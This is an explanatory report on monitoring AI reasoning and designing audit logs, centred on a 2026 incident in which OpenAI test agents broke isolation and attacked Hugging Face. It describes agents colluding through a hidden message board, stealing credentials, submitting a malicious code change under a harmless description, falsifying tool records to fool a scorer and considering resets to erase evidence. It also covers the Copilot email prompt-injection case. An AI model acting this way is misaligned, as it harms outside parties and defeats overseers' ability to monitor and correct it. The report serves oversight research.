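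OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared monitors given only a model's reasoning, only its actions (tool calls, their results and the final answer), or everything, using 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better with the reasoning than with the actions, and monitors given everything generally did best. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unusual because its actions were relatively revealing and its reasoning was the least informative of any model tested.

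Some of these evaluations ask why a model gave its answer, so their results don't necessarily contradict the theorem that an ideal reader of the output is never worse. In one, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D, and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced the model. The monitor can't tell from the letter "D" alone, because it would look the same either way, but the reasoning may mention the professor.

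Other evaluations concern a property of the output, such as whether the model tampered with a program's tests. The reasoning can't hold more information about that property than the output does, so its advantage must be that it is easier for a real monitor to use. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that GPT-4o could detect cheating by o3-mini, a stronger model, from its reasoning, and that reading the reasoning could work far better than reading only the actions.

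The monitors missed some misconduct. In one evaluation, the model's tools failed and it sometimes claimed to have finished the task anyway. Guan and colleagues think such a lie probably requires no reasoning, which fits Korbak and colleagues' view that monitoring is most reliable for misconduct that requires some reasoning.

Guan and colleagues also looked for the decline that Korbak and colleagues feared, in two of OpenAI's large training runs. Average scores rose early in training and then mostly held steady, although those for GPT-5.1 Codex Max dipped noticeably in the middle. These results are more reassuring than those from Qwen, but they cover only two runs at one company. The monitors were also all OpenAI models, which might have made OpenAI's models look easier to monitor.

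Newer studies mostly agree that reasoning helps:

- *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that access to the reasoning improved detection when an agent revealed a forbidden side task there but not in its tool calls. Its main tests still use only actions, because reasoning may be unavailable or misleading.
- *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that run the same layers several times before writing each token. Monitors did much worse with actions alone than with the reasoning. In several examples from one small model, more loops made the final answer shorter and removed its explanation of how a cue in the prompt had mattered, while the reasoning still contained it.

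In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of their datasets, so other developers can now report comparable scores. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports such scores for a new model, Beam. On tasks where the monitor must identify the steps of a solution, Beam was about as easy to monitor as GLM-5.3-Flash.

### When customers see only a summary

Most of these experiments require the full reasoning, which customers of the largest providers don't receive. Guan and colleagues had to leave recent Gemini and Claude models out of their comparison for this reason.

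Anthropic's documentation, *Thinking*, says that no setting returns the raw reasoning. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but on newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, they get it only if they ask for it. OpenAI's API doesn't return the raw reasoning of GPT-6.2 Astra either, according to the company's current guide. An earlier guide, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, said that OpenAI showed users only summaries, for safety.

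A summary made from the reasoning can't contain more information about any property than the reasoning does. Suppose the refund agent has refused a request for one of four equally likely reasons, and the correct one appears in its reasoning. For someone who knows the request was refused, the full reasoning provides 2 bits about the reason. A summary that reveals only that the reason was unrelated to the item provides 1 bit, because it leaves two possibilities, a missed deadline and suspected fraud. A summary that reveals only that the agent checked the request against the shop's rules provides 0 bits.

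The customer still has the output, so an ideal reader loses no information about the output's properties. A real reader may lose a lot, because the reasoning is often easier to use than the output. Even an ideal reader may lose information about why the model acted as it did.

Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning. A provider could measure how much its summaries preserve by giving the same monitor the full reasoning in some cases and the summary in others, then comparing the monitor's scores on examples where the truth is known.

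Both companies also give customers an encrypted copy of the reasoning to send back with later requests, so that the model can continue from it. As with the shop's encrypted log, a customer can't read this copy without the key, but the provider can decrypt it.

Asking the model follow-up questions is only a partial substitute. OpenAI found that questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" made misconduct easier to detect, especially when the model had originally reasoned only briefly. But the improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's answer and not the new reasoning behind it, and customers would normally see only the answer. On several recent Claude models, a request to write out the internal reasoning in the reply may also get a refusal.

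Korbak and colleagues warn that if customers can see all of the reasoning, developers might feel pressure to train it to look harmless, which could make it less informative for every monitor, including the developers' own. They therefore make no recommendation on whether to show it. Customers who need the full reasoning can run an open-weight model themselves. For example, anyone who runs OpenAI's gpt-oss models can read and store the raw reasoning, as OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes.

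## What could investigators reconstruct after the 2026 Hugging Face incident?

Investigators could reconstruct most of what the AI agents did, and much of their reasoning, because two separate records of the same events survived.

In July 2026, OpenAI tested agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a particular security flaw. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated found a way to leave each other messages on an internal server. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

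OpenAI let three outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, examine the evidence in its offices over six days. Two work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what they found.

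The messages and the transcripts each helped the investigators understand the other. The messages were terse and hard to follow without knowing what the agents posting them were doing. The investigators first thought that "PHASEONE" meant a stage of some project, but learned that it was an agent's name once they had nearly all the transcripts. They were also unsure whether a name on the board always meant the same agent, because anyone could post under any name. They traced messages back to transcripts and found that it usually did.

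Investigators still have not read everything on the board. Agents sent files by cutting them into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The investigators identified 5,855 such files and decoded 4,489 of them, but inspected far fewer.

### Measuring the gaps

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much these left out, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found transcripts for only three of them. A more thorough search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

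The result led OpenAI to invite the investigators back and give them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time OpenAI had selected the transcripts with a simple search for every agent that had interacted with the main board during the week of the attack. Wijk and colleagues drew another 100 messages and had an AI agent search for the action that produced each one. The agent found the action for 93 messages. For six more, it found the likely author but not the action, in some cases because the transcript ended too early.

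The investigators concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured just over 90% of it. The difference is activity by those agents that was missing from the transcripts the investigators had. A sample of 100 can't give a precise figure, since 93 matches are compatible with a true share from about 86% to 97%.

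The test works because the board is side information about the transcripts. If the board holds a message that no transcript shows anyone writing, the transcripts are incomplete. But the test can't detect activity that left no message on the board. Agents also communicated in other ways, such as by sharing files on an outside service. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through that server. The investigators thought this plausible but didn't check it carefully.

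Both records also came from OpenAI, so comparing them couldn't reveal an event missing from both. When OpenAI copied the board on July 20, agents had already gained administrator access to the machines it ran on. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages and never saw an attempt succeed, but they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy.

### Messages an agent didn't remember sending

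Each agent worked in a container, a closed-off environment on a computer, which sometimes reset to an earlier state. A reset removed the latest part of both the transcript and the agent's memory, but the messages the agent had posted stayed on the board. After a reset, one agent found some of its own messages and remarked in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them.

That agent could learn from the board what it had written, but not why. Neither the agent nor the investigators could recover its reasoning from the lost period. An exact replay would need, among other things, every message from other agents that it had read in that time. Some agents began to save backups of their notes on the board so they could resume work after a reset.

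Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased 3–4% of what the agents did after they found the board. OpenAI removed some details of the calculation from the published report.

A reset could also have helped an agent hide its actions. Many agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and one considered causing a reset to erase the evidence. The investigators found no sign that any agent managed this by July 13, but a successful reset would have erased the record of the attempt. The agents' long discussions of resets on the board, and their long history of failing to cause them, gave the investigators a better reason to doubt that it happened.

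Even a complete transcript wouldn't answer every question. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and the investigators don't know why. They suspect that something outside the agents ended the runs, since they hadn't seen agents discuss a shared deadline. If so, the agents' states held almost no information about the cause, and the investigators would need records from the system that ran the agents to find it.

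### Estimating when things happened

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available.

Agents sometimes learned the time while they worked, for example by checking the computer's clock. The investigators used these moments as fixed points and estimated the times in between by counting steps. If an agent checked the clock at 14:00 and again at 14:10, with 20 steps between, the investigators would place the tenth step at 14:05.

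To test the method, Wijk and colleagues hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 such tests, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. The tests overstate the method's accuracy because agents tended to see the time repeatedly within short periods, so a hidden time usually had close neighbours.

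OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The investigators' estimates were right to within a few seconds for the ten actions at which an agent had seen a clock, and to within a few minutes for the ten that fell between such moments. Twenty cases are too few to rule out rare large errors, but the lookups show that OpenAI's systems still held exact times, which were just hard to retrieve.

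An error of a few minutes can matter when determining which agent copied which, though it rarely matters in an account of several days. At least three agents seem to have falsified tool records before the agent whose technique the others adopted did, but the investigators note that their estimated times may be wrong.

### Falsified tool records

When an agent uses a tool, the transcript records the command and its result. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent had tampered with some of these entries, so they don't match what happened. The agents hoped to convince the scorer that they had solved their tasks in the permitted way, but according to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read transcripts.

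All the falsified records the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. The agents also wrote openly about the tampering in their reasoning and showed no interest in falsifying that reasoning. But the search missed several cases the investigators knew about, and more skilful tampering would have been harder to find.

The 7% is the share of transcripts with at least one falsified entry, so the share of false entries must be far smaller. But that share doesn't determine how much information the log lost. If an accident corrupts one record in a thousand at random, a record that answers a yes-or-no question with even odds still provides about 0.99 bits. Now suppose a cheating agent produces a thousand records and replaces the only one that would reveal the cheating with what an honest agent's log would contain. The error rate is the same, but the two agents' logs look identical,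 so an auditor gets 0 bits about which of them cheated.

A log's error rate is a poor guide to how much investigators can reconstruct from it if whoever caused the errors could choose where to put them. In this incident, the agents were trying to fool a program and rarely seemed to think about human readers, which helped the investigators.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, but the outside investigators found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different log, but neither report explains the difference.

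### AI agents as analysts

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even if each had only one million, someone reading 250 words a minute full-time would need more than 30 years to finish them. The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using about $400,000 in free credits from the company. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it.

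This added a step between the event and the explanation, and the analysts sometimes lost a lot of information. One analyst overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool records, which the investigators discovered only on their third visit.

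The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first analyst might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents on the board had approved it.

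GPT-5.6 Sol had also been the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying in its analysis but aren't confident they would have noticed.

While they were at OpenAI, the investigators could correct mistakes by checking the transcripts. After they left, they had only their notes and the analysts' summaries. Their report describes an agent that had promised other agents it would run an experiment likely to ruin its chances at its own task. It hesitated, then seemed to decide to go ahead. The summary doesn't make clear whether it ran the experiment, and the investigators added the story after they had lost access to the transcript, which might have settled the question.

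The analysts were still worth using. Without them, three people could have read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts in six days, so most of the information would have gone unused.

Readers of the published report see less of the agents' original reasoning than the investigators did. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of that reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim quotations in the public version. The investigators paraphrased other passages and marked places where they weren't sure what the original meant.

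### Warnings that OpenAI already had

OpenAI's records contained important evidence two weeks before the attack. OpenAI reports that a security tool raised an alert on June 27. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the server as an improvised message board, and advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On July 5, after the agents' heavy use had made the server unavailable, staff found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know that the message board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

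Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The information was in the log, and some employees had extracted it, but it didn't reach the people who could have used it. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

Investigators needed a second company's records to connect the agents to the attack. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because its attacker had stolen them, and it had come across the name of OpenAI's server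 in its own investigation. These matches showed that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

### Gone, out of scope or withheld

The investigators had to leave many questions open, for quite different reasons.

| Question | Obstacle | Evidence that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| What was an agent thinking just before a reset? | The reset erased it | Messages the agent had posted |
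| What really happened when an agent falsified a tool record? | The transcript recorded something else | The agent's reasoning and its preparations |
| How did agents learn to leave each other messages? | Out of scope | OpenAI's records of training |
| What did agents do to OpenAI's systems after July 13? | Out of scope | OpenAI's logs |
| How did OpenAI train the main model? | OpenAI removed the details | OpenAI's internal documents |
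| Would the model behave the same way on a task it could solve? | OpenAI had locked the model away | The model itself |

Only the first two involve information that is missing from the transcripts. OpenAI could answer the other four questions by giving outsiders more access.

OpenAI limited the outside investigation to seven questions and the period from June 26 to July 13. OpenAI's own timeline, which runs from April 20 to July 20, describes how agents began leaving each other notes during training in May and how agents broke into more of OpenAI's systems on July 19. The outside investigators didn't examine either event.

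About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. After the incident, OpenAI encrypted the model and restricted access, and told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use it either. New runs would have allowed experiments, though they wouldn't have recovered the reasoning that resets erased. Agents usually started looking for ways to cheat when a task was impossible to solve as intended, so the investigators could have run the same model on solvable tasks and measured how often it still joined other agents.

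It is less clear what happened to an earlier message board. OpenAI told the investigators that it had moved to a new server on July 6 and that the move erased all the messages on the old one. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the move. OpenAI's report says the company preserved the old server's storage, and it quotes a note that an agent left in May. If the stored copy includes the messages, they aren't lost, and the investigators never saw them.

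OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the places they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

Some critics of these terms said that the team was too small, that the scope was too narrow, and that it was unwise to let a model that had taken part in the attack analyse the evidence. Others said that a report is not independent if the company under investigation can edit it and decide whether to invite its authors back. They wanted access and editorial freedom like that of official accident investigators.

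The objection to the report's scope is hard to answer, because the report can't show how the behaviour arose or how common it is. The investigators did obtain more complete records than their terms suggest. They measured how much the first set of transcripts left out, and OpenAI responded by supplying a much larger set, though the investigators had no power to demand it.

OpenAI's report leaves out much of the underlying evidence. It contains neither the prompt OpenAI gave the agents nor any code, whereas Hugging Face's account of the attack includes code and evidence from its systems (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's account, so the two are not entirely separate.

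Hugging Face asked OpenAI to release the agents' transcripts. According to eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*, OpenAI promised a technical report instead and, at that point, hadn't publicly agreed to release the transcripts. The article suggests that OpenAI could first remove passwords and details of security flaws, since researchers don't need them to study how the agents behaved. On September 25, researchers from Parse published their own technical reconstruction of the agents' activity. According to the AI Incident Database, OpenAI said their findings were consistent with activity it was already investigating.

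## What should an audit trail keep when future questions are unknown?

An audit trail is a log kept so that others can later check what a system did, who allowed it and why. After the Hugging Face attack, outside investigators found out how much their transcripts left out by comparing them with a second record. A designer can look for gaps before the system has run, by checking whether two different pasts would leave the same entries in the planned log.

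### The two-histories test

A log is enough to answer an auditor's question only if no two possible histories of the system have different answers but leave the same log. The refund agent's log is enough to answer "Did the agent approve the request?" but not "Why did the agent refuse?", because the agent could have refused for different reasons and left the same log.

One pair is enough to prove that there is a gap, but a designer who finds no pair may have failed to think of one. Checking every combination is easy with eight reasons and one logged word, but impossible with a language model that reads whatever customers send it.

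In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out that Copilot may have mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own requests, or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The public accounts fit both explanations. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, but outsiders can't judge how good the fix is without knowing which mistake it had to prevent. Ezell and colleagues say that investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and records of Microsoft's changes to its defences.

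The test also shows how large a missing log field has to be. If we group the histories that produce the same log, the field needs at least as many possible values as the largest number of different answers in any group. Each outcome in the refund log is compatible with four reasons, so a field with four values, or 2 bits, is enough to identify the reason.

### A code for the reason

Together, the outcome and the new field take up 3 bits. The shop could use the same 3 bits to log a single code from 1 to 8 that identifies both the reason and the outcome. A million decisions would take 3 million bits, or 375 kilobytes, which is smaller than many phone photos. Logging the outcome separately as well would bring the total to 500 kilobytes. It would add no information if both entries were always correct, but it would expose some errors, such as "refused" next to the code for a damaged item.

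The code supplies the missing information only if it records what caused the decision. In an ordinary program, each rule can log its own number when it decides a case. If the agent is a language model, the shop can have the model choose the code first, then have a simple program approve or refuse the request based on it. The code then determines the outcome, although the log still doesn't show why the model chose it.

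Suppose instead that another program fills in the codes every night from the outcomes. The new column has eight values and looks just as informative, but the program made it from the log alone, so the log still holds 1 bit about the reason. A model that picks the code after its decision, with the conversation still in context, may do better. If its code is right 70% of the time, and otherwise equally likely to be any of the other three reasons for the same outcome, the log holds about 1.64 bits.

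Even accurate codes cover only the reasons their designer thought of. If a hidden instruction in a customer's email makes the agent refuse, none of the eight codes is right, but the agent will still log one of them.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a question that nobody foresaw about AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests. Researchers discovered only later that error messages had included folder names such as "benchmark", from which a model could infer that it was being tested. Error messages look like clutter that a designer trying to keep logs small would leave out.

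### Keeping what determines the rest

A designer who doesn't know what questions will come up later is better off keeping a system's inputs than conclusions drawn from them, because replay can regenerate the system's full state from the inputs, the random choices and the exact software.

Storing every token takes far more space than storing only the reason codes, but the total is still small. Suppose a refund request takes 5,000 tokens, including the agent's reasoning, and each token takes 17 bits to store. A million requests then need about 10.6 gigabytes, which is roughly 28,000 times as much as the reason codes but still fits on a cheap memory stick.

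Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers, and the companies that deploy agents, store complete records of the model's inputs and outputs by default: prompts, web pages and other outside information, reasoning, actions and answers. They recommend the same for every other component, such as the filters and the code that passes messages between the model and its tools. If a coding agent fails to fix a bug, the model may have overlooked an error message, or the surrounding software may never have shown it the message. Investigators can tell which happened if the surrounding software is logged too. Each record should also have a timestamp, the location, an anonymised identifier for the user and the session, and an identifier for the model or component.

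Their list for tools is more detailed. It includes what the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, any errors, and whether the agent used the customer's password, the developer's password or its own account. It also includes the tool's state before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. A transcript may lack some of this. For example, a browser agent's log may consist of screenshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session.

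Developers should keep records of how they built, trained and tested the system, and of what changed in each new version. An incident report should give the system's exact version and any settings that aren't sensitive, such as the temperature and random seed. Ezell and colleagues include these mainly so that investigators can reproduce the incident.

Ezell and colleagues propose that developers store complete logs for a fixed period and extend it if an incident needs further investigation. Developers could set a longer period from the start where mistakes are more likely or more serious, as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can spend a user's money. At the time of the proposal, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its rules. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores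 nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, and suggest that developers offer such agreements only to customers who meet strict conditions.

### Questions that no transcript can answer

Some questions about an incident concern what the system would have done in other circumstances. Two models could produce the same transcript during an attack even if only one of them would have gone on to do something worse. Any record of the attack is the same for both, so an investigator has to run the model to find out.

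On July 28, 2026, METR published a proposal for how outside researchers could investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out whether an agent would have been willing to do worse under different conditions, whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct, and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

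The investigators would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts or the environments in which the agents worked, and interviews with staff. They would need permission to search the training data with a classifier, for example to count how often similar incidents had happened during training. For a more thorough investigation, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the resulting model's behaviour changes.

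*Model Incrimination*, a paper on how to tell whether worrying behaviour comes from bad intent, shows why it is useful to have both transcripts and a working model. Investigators read the model's written reasoning to form hypotheses about why it acted, then test those hypotheses by changing the environment. Someone with only the transcript could form hypotheses but not test them this way. Since nobody knows the true reason, the paper relies on several independent experiments that support the same explanation.

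Storing the model takes little space compared with storing its output. If a model has 100 billion weights of 16 bits each, one copy takes 200 gigabytes and can be used with every transcript the model produced. The environment can be harder to preserve, because it may include websites and servers that belong to other people.

Both proposals call for complete logs and for rerunning the same model, but they differ on training data. Ezell and colleagues ask for documentation about it, whereas METR wants to search it directly. Documentation is a summary, and it may omit what an investigator needs because whoever wrote it didn't know what the investigator would look for.

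Neither proposal helps if the developer keeps the evidence but won't let anyone see it. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations, including METR, would assess its internal models and safeguards. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. Another assessor, Transluce, has access only to the models, documents and researchers OpenAI approved in advance. METR had said in October that outside experts should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee.

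### Who authorised the action?

A log can contain every step an agent took and still not show whether anyone had authorized those steps. Suppose the shop normally gives customers 30 days to return an item, but the agent refuses a request on day 20 because the deadline was 14 days. A manager may have shortened the deadline the week before, or the agent may have loaded a draft of new rules that nobody had approved. The two histories can look identical unless the log records which version of the rules the agent used and who approved it. If the shop keeps the old versions and a record of each approval, the log only needs a version number for each decision. At 16 bits each, these numbers would add 2 megabytes per million decisions.

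Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a trace can record an agent's tool calls without recording the version of the policy that allowed them. They say auditors need the permissions and policy versions as well as the events. They follow an action through seven stages: permission, the action itself, the trace it leaves, a checkpoint where someone could have stopped it, a check of the result, repair, and a way to challenge the action.

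Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers, and counted how many clearly described each of several safeguards. Forty clearly described tools, and 37 clearly described monitoring traces. Only six made clear where the checkpoints were, and only four made clear whether whoever checked the result was independent of the agent. Two explained clearly how to repair the damage, and one explained clearly how to challenge an action. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with enough technical detail to examine, so the sample isn't representative. The counts also leave out safeguards that companies have but don't describe in public.

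Shi and DiFranzo also complain that a company may have a complete technical trace of an action while the person harmed by it has received no notice, has no reference number for the action and doesn't know how to get it corrected. If an agent cancels the wrong passenger's booking, the airline may have a full log of how this happened while the passenger has none of that information. They suggest giving each group its own view of the record, with all the views tied to the same identifier. A passenger would see which action affected them, on what authority it was taken, and which organisation was responsible.

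### How evidence gets lost

Six common steps between an event and an investigation can remove evidence. For each step, the table gives two histories that the step can make indistinguishable, and what investigators would receive instead under the proposals.

| Step | Two histories that may then leave the same log | What Ezell and colleagues or METR want kept |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering out some kinds of entry | The agent never looked up the order / the lookup failed | Attempted actions and tool errors |
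| Sampling, or keeping only some cases | The agent refused this customer for lateness / for suspected fraud | Complete logs |
| Truncation of long entries | The customer's email ended with thanks / with hidden instructions | Complete inputs |
| Summarising | The agent considered fraud and dismissed it / never considered it | The model's reasoning |
| Redaction of personal details | One customer made eleven returns / eleven customers made one each | Anonymised user identifiers |
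| Expiry, or deletion after a fixed time | The agent refused nobody in March / refused a thousand people | Logs kept longer once an investigation begins |

Sampling works well for questions about averages. If the shop keeps a random 1% of a million decisions, it can estimate the share of refusals to within about one percentage point. But when a customer complains about a decision, there is a 99% chance that the shop has no record of it. If the agent did something outrageous in five of the million cases, the sample has a 95% chance of missing all five. Keeping 10% of the conversations preserves each of those in full, but keeping each line of the log with a 10% chance would almost never preserve a whole conversation.

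Filtering is harmless if it happens when someone reads the log rather than when the system writes it. Dubois and colleagues excluded empty and incomplete runs from their analysis of a set of cybersecurity tests by copying only the complete runs from an archive into a separate database. If somebody later asks why some runs never finished, the evidence is still in the archive.

When a program discards something, it should record what it removed. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether a missing entry was deleted or never written. A note like "1,204 entries deleted on 1 May under the 30-day rule" takes a few dozen bytes. Redaction can also replace each name with a consistent code instead of a blank, so a reader can still see that eleven returns came from one person.

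Expiry is the hardest to plan for, because the retention period starts when the event happens, not when somebody notices it. Help Net Security's *Companies are discarding the logs they need to catch a breach* notes that an intrusion can go undetected for weeks or months. OpenAI's staff connected their agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20, 2026, but the agents had begun leaving each other notes during training in May. If the company had deleted its records after 30 days, the records from May would have been gone by then.

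Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a US federal agency for AI incidents modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board. The board can demand evidence after an aircraft accident, and operators must preserve the wreckage and their records, but this duty protects only what still exists when it begins.

### How much do companies throw away?

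The best recent figures come from Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, including their logs. It commissioned a survey of 450 senior managers at large companies that use AI or are exploring it. According to Dynatrace's *The State of Log Management in 2026* (2026), half of the companies estimate that they discard or never collect an average of 86% of their logs because of cost, even after filtering and aggregating the logs to reduce their volume.

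The key findings in a Dynatrace (2026) press release misleadingly state that organisations exclude an average of 86% of their log data, without mentioning that this average covers only about half of them. If the other half excluded no data for cost reasons, the average across all organisations would be about 43%.

The managers were estimating, and Dynatrace benefits if companies believe their current tools force them to discard evidence. The survey also covers logs of all kinds, so it doesn't show what share of AI agents' transcripts companies delete.

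Losing 86% of the volume may mean losing much less than 86% of the information. A server that reports "all well" every second writes 86,400 entries a day, and a single line giving their number and times could replace them without loss. Dynatrace itself says that logs are often repetitive, but that current tools are bad at separating valuable entries from noise. Companies that delete entries indiscriminately may lose much more than repetition, and we can't tell from the percentage alone whether they do.

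Help Net Security discusses who decides which logs to cut. It is usually a team with a budget to meet, while the people who need the logs after a break-in work in another department. The team that deletes the logs sees the saving at once but may never hear about the questions that later go unanswered.

### What a hash adds

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing a single character gives a completely different result. Nobody has publicly shown how to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the shop gives an auditor the hash of each day's log at midnight, the auditor can later recalculate it from the shop's copy and see whether anyone has altered the file since.

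Hashes can also reveal missing entries. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so removing an entry from the middle breaks the chain. Someone could still delete the most recent entries and leave a shorter chain that looks valid, unless the latest hash is also stored where they can't alter it.

A hash can't bring back a deleted log. The program made the hash from the log, so by the data processing inequality the hash can't contain more information about the events than the log did. It has room for far less. If a gigabyte of log holds 8 billion bits of information, a 256-bit hash keeps at most 256 of them. If an old backup turns up, the hash can still confirm that it is genuine.

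However, a hash can reveal deleted text that had only a few possible values. Suppose the shop deletes the reason codes but keeps a separate hash of each one. Anyone can calculate the hashes of the eight codes and see which one matches, so the hash still holds all 3 bits about the reason. Plain hashes are therefore a poor way to hide personal data such as phone numbers, since a computer can try them all. Adding a long secret random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

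A hash also can't show that an entry was true. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified some of their own tool records, and a hash calculated afterwards would have matched the false version. A program outside the agent's control therefore has to record what each tool returns before the hash is calculated. In a post of October 6, 2026, METR argued that the tools for observing AI systems should count as security-critical infrastructure, because the systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

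### The case against keeping everything

Any detail that lets an auditor tell two histories apart also lets a thief or a curious employee do so. Customers tell a refund agent about their health, addresses and money troubles, and a complete log preserves all of it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and keep it no longer than those purposes require. Answering questions that somebody might ask one day hardly counts as a specified purpose.

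A shop can reduce the risk without losing the evidence. Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports contain redacted logs, with fuller versions available to investigators who ask. The shop could also encrypt each customer's records with a separate key and have someone outside the company hold the keys. Destroying a customer's 32-byte key then makes that customer's records unreadable in every backup, to investigators as well as thieves. No method avoids the choice between keeping evidence and protecting privacy, because the answer to an auditor's question may itself be the private fact, such as whether the agent refused someone because of an illness.

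Detailed logs of an agent's work often also record in detail what the people who work with it do. Shi and DiFranzo cite research by Chappidi and colleagues, who found that keeping records for accountability can change how an organisation works, raise fears of surveillance and meet with resistance. Employees who expect someone to read every message may settle delicate matters by phone, and then even a log of every message will omit the most important conversations.

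Cost also limits what a company can keep. The managers in Dynatrace's survey said their companies spent an average of nearly $2.5 million a year on logs, and that AI had increased the volume of logs and similar data by 93% in twelve months. That sum covers collecting, indexing and searching logs as well as storing them, so a company could spend less by leaving most of its logs in a slow, cheap archive with no index. Searching such an archive is tedious, and 74% of the managers complained about the cost and delay of making stored logs usable again. But a delay of some days may be acceptable for an investigation that happens once in two years.

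More text can also make a log harder to use. Dubois and colleagues describe a cybersecurity test with 400 attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens each, or up to a billion in total, and say that reading every transcript in a large dataset is impractical. They recommend reading a sample and searching the rest with a program. But when they searched for agents that had refused a task, using words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", they found a few cases and missed refusals that were worded differently. AI agents can read more, but the analyses they wrote for the Hugging Face investigators contained mistakes.

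These difficulties justify building a good index or a shorter working copy, but not deleting the original, which a better program might be able to read next year.

Large logs carry another risk if AI agents act on what they read there. Help Net Security points out that an attacker could insert entries that steer an agent towards the wrong action. An archive is less exposed if agents can't write to it and read it only during investigations.

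### What the EU's AI Act requires

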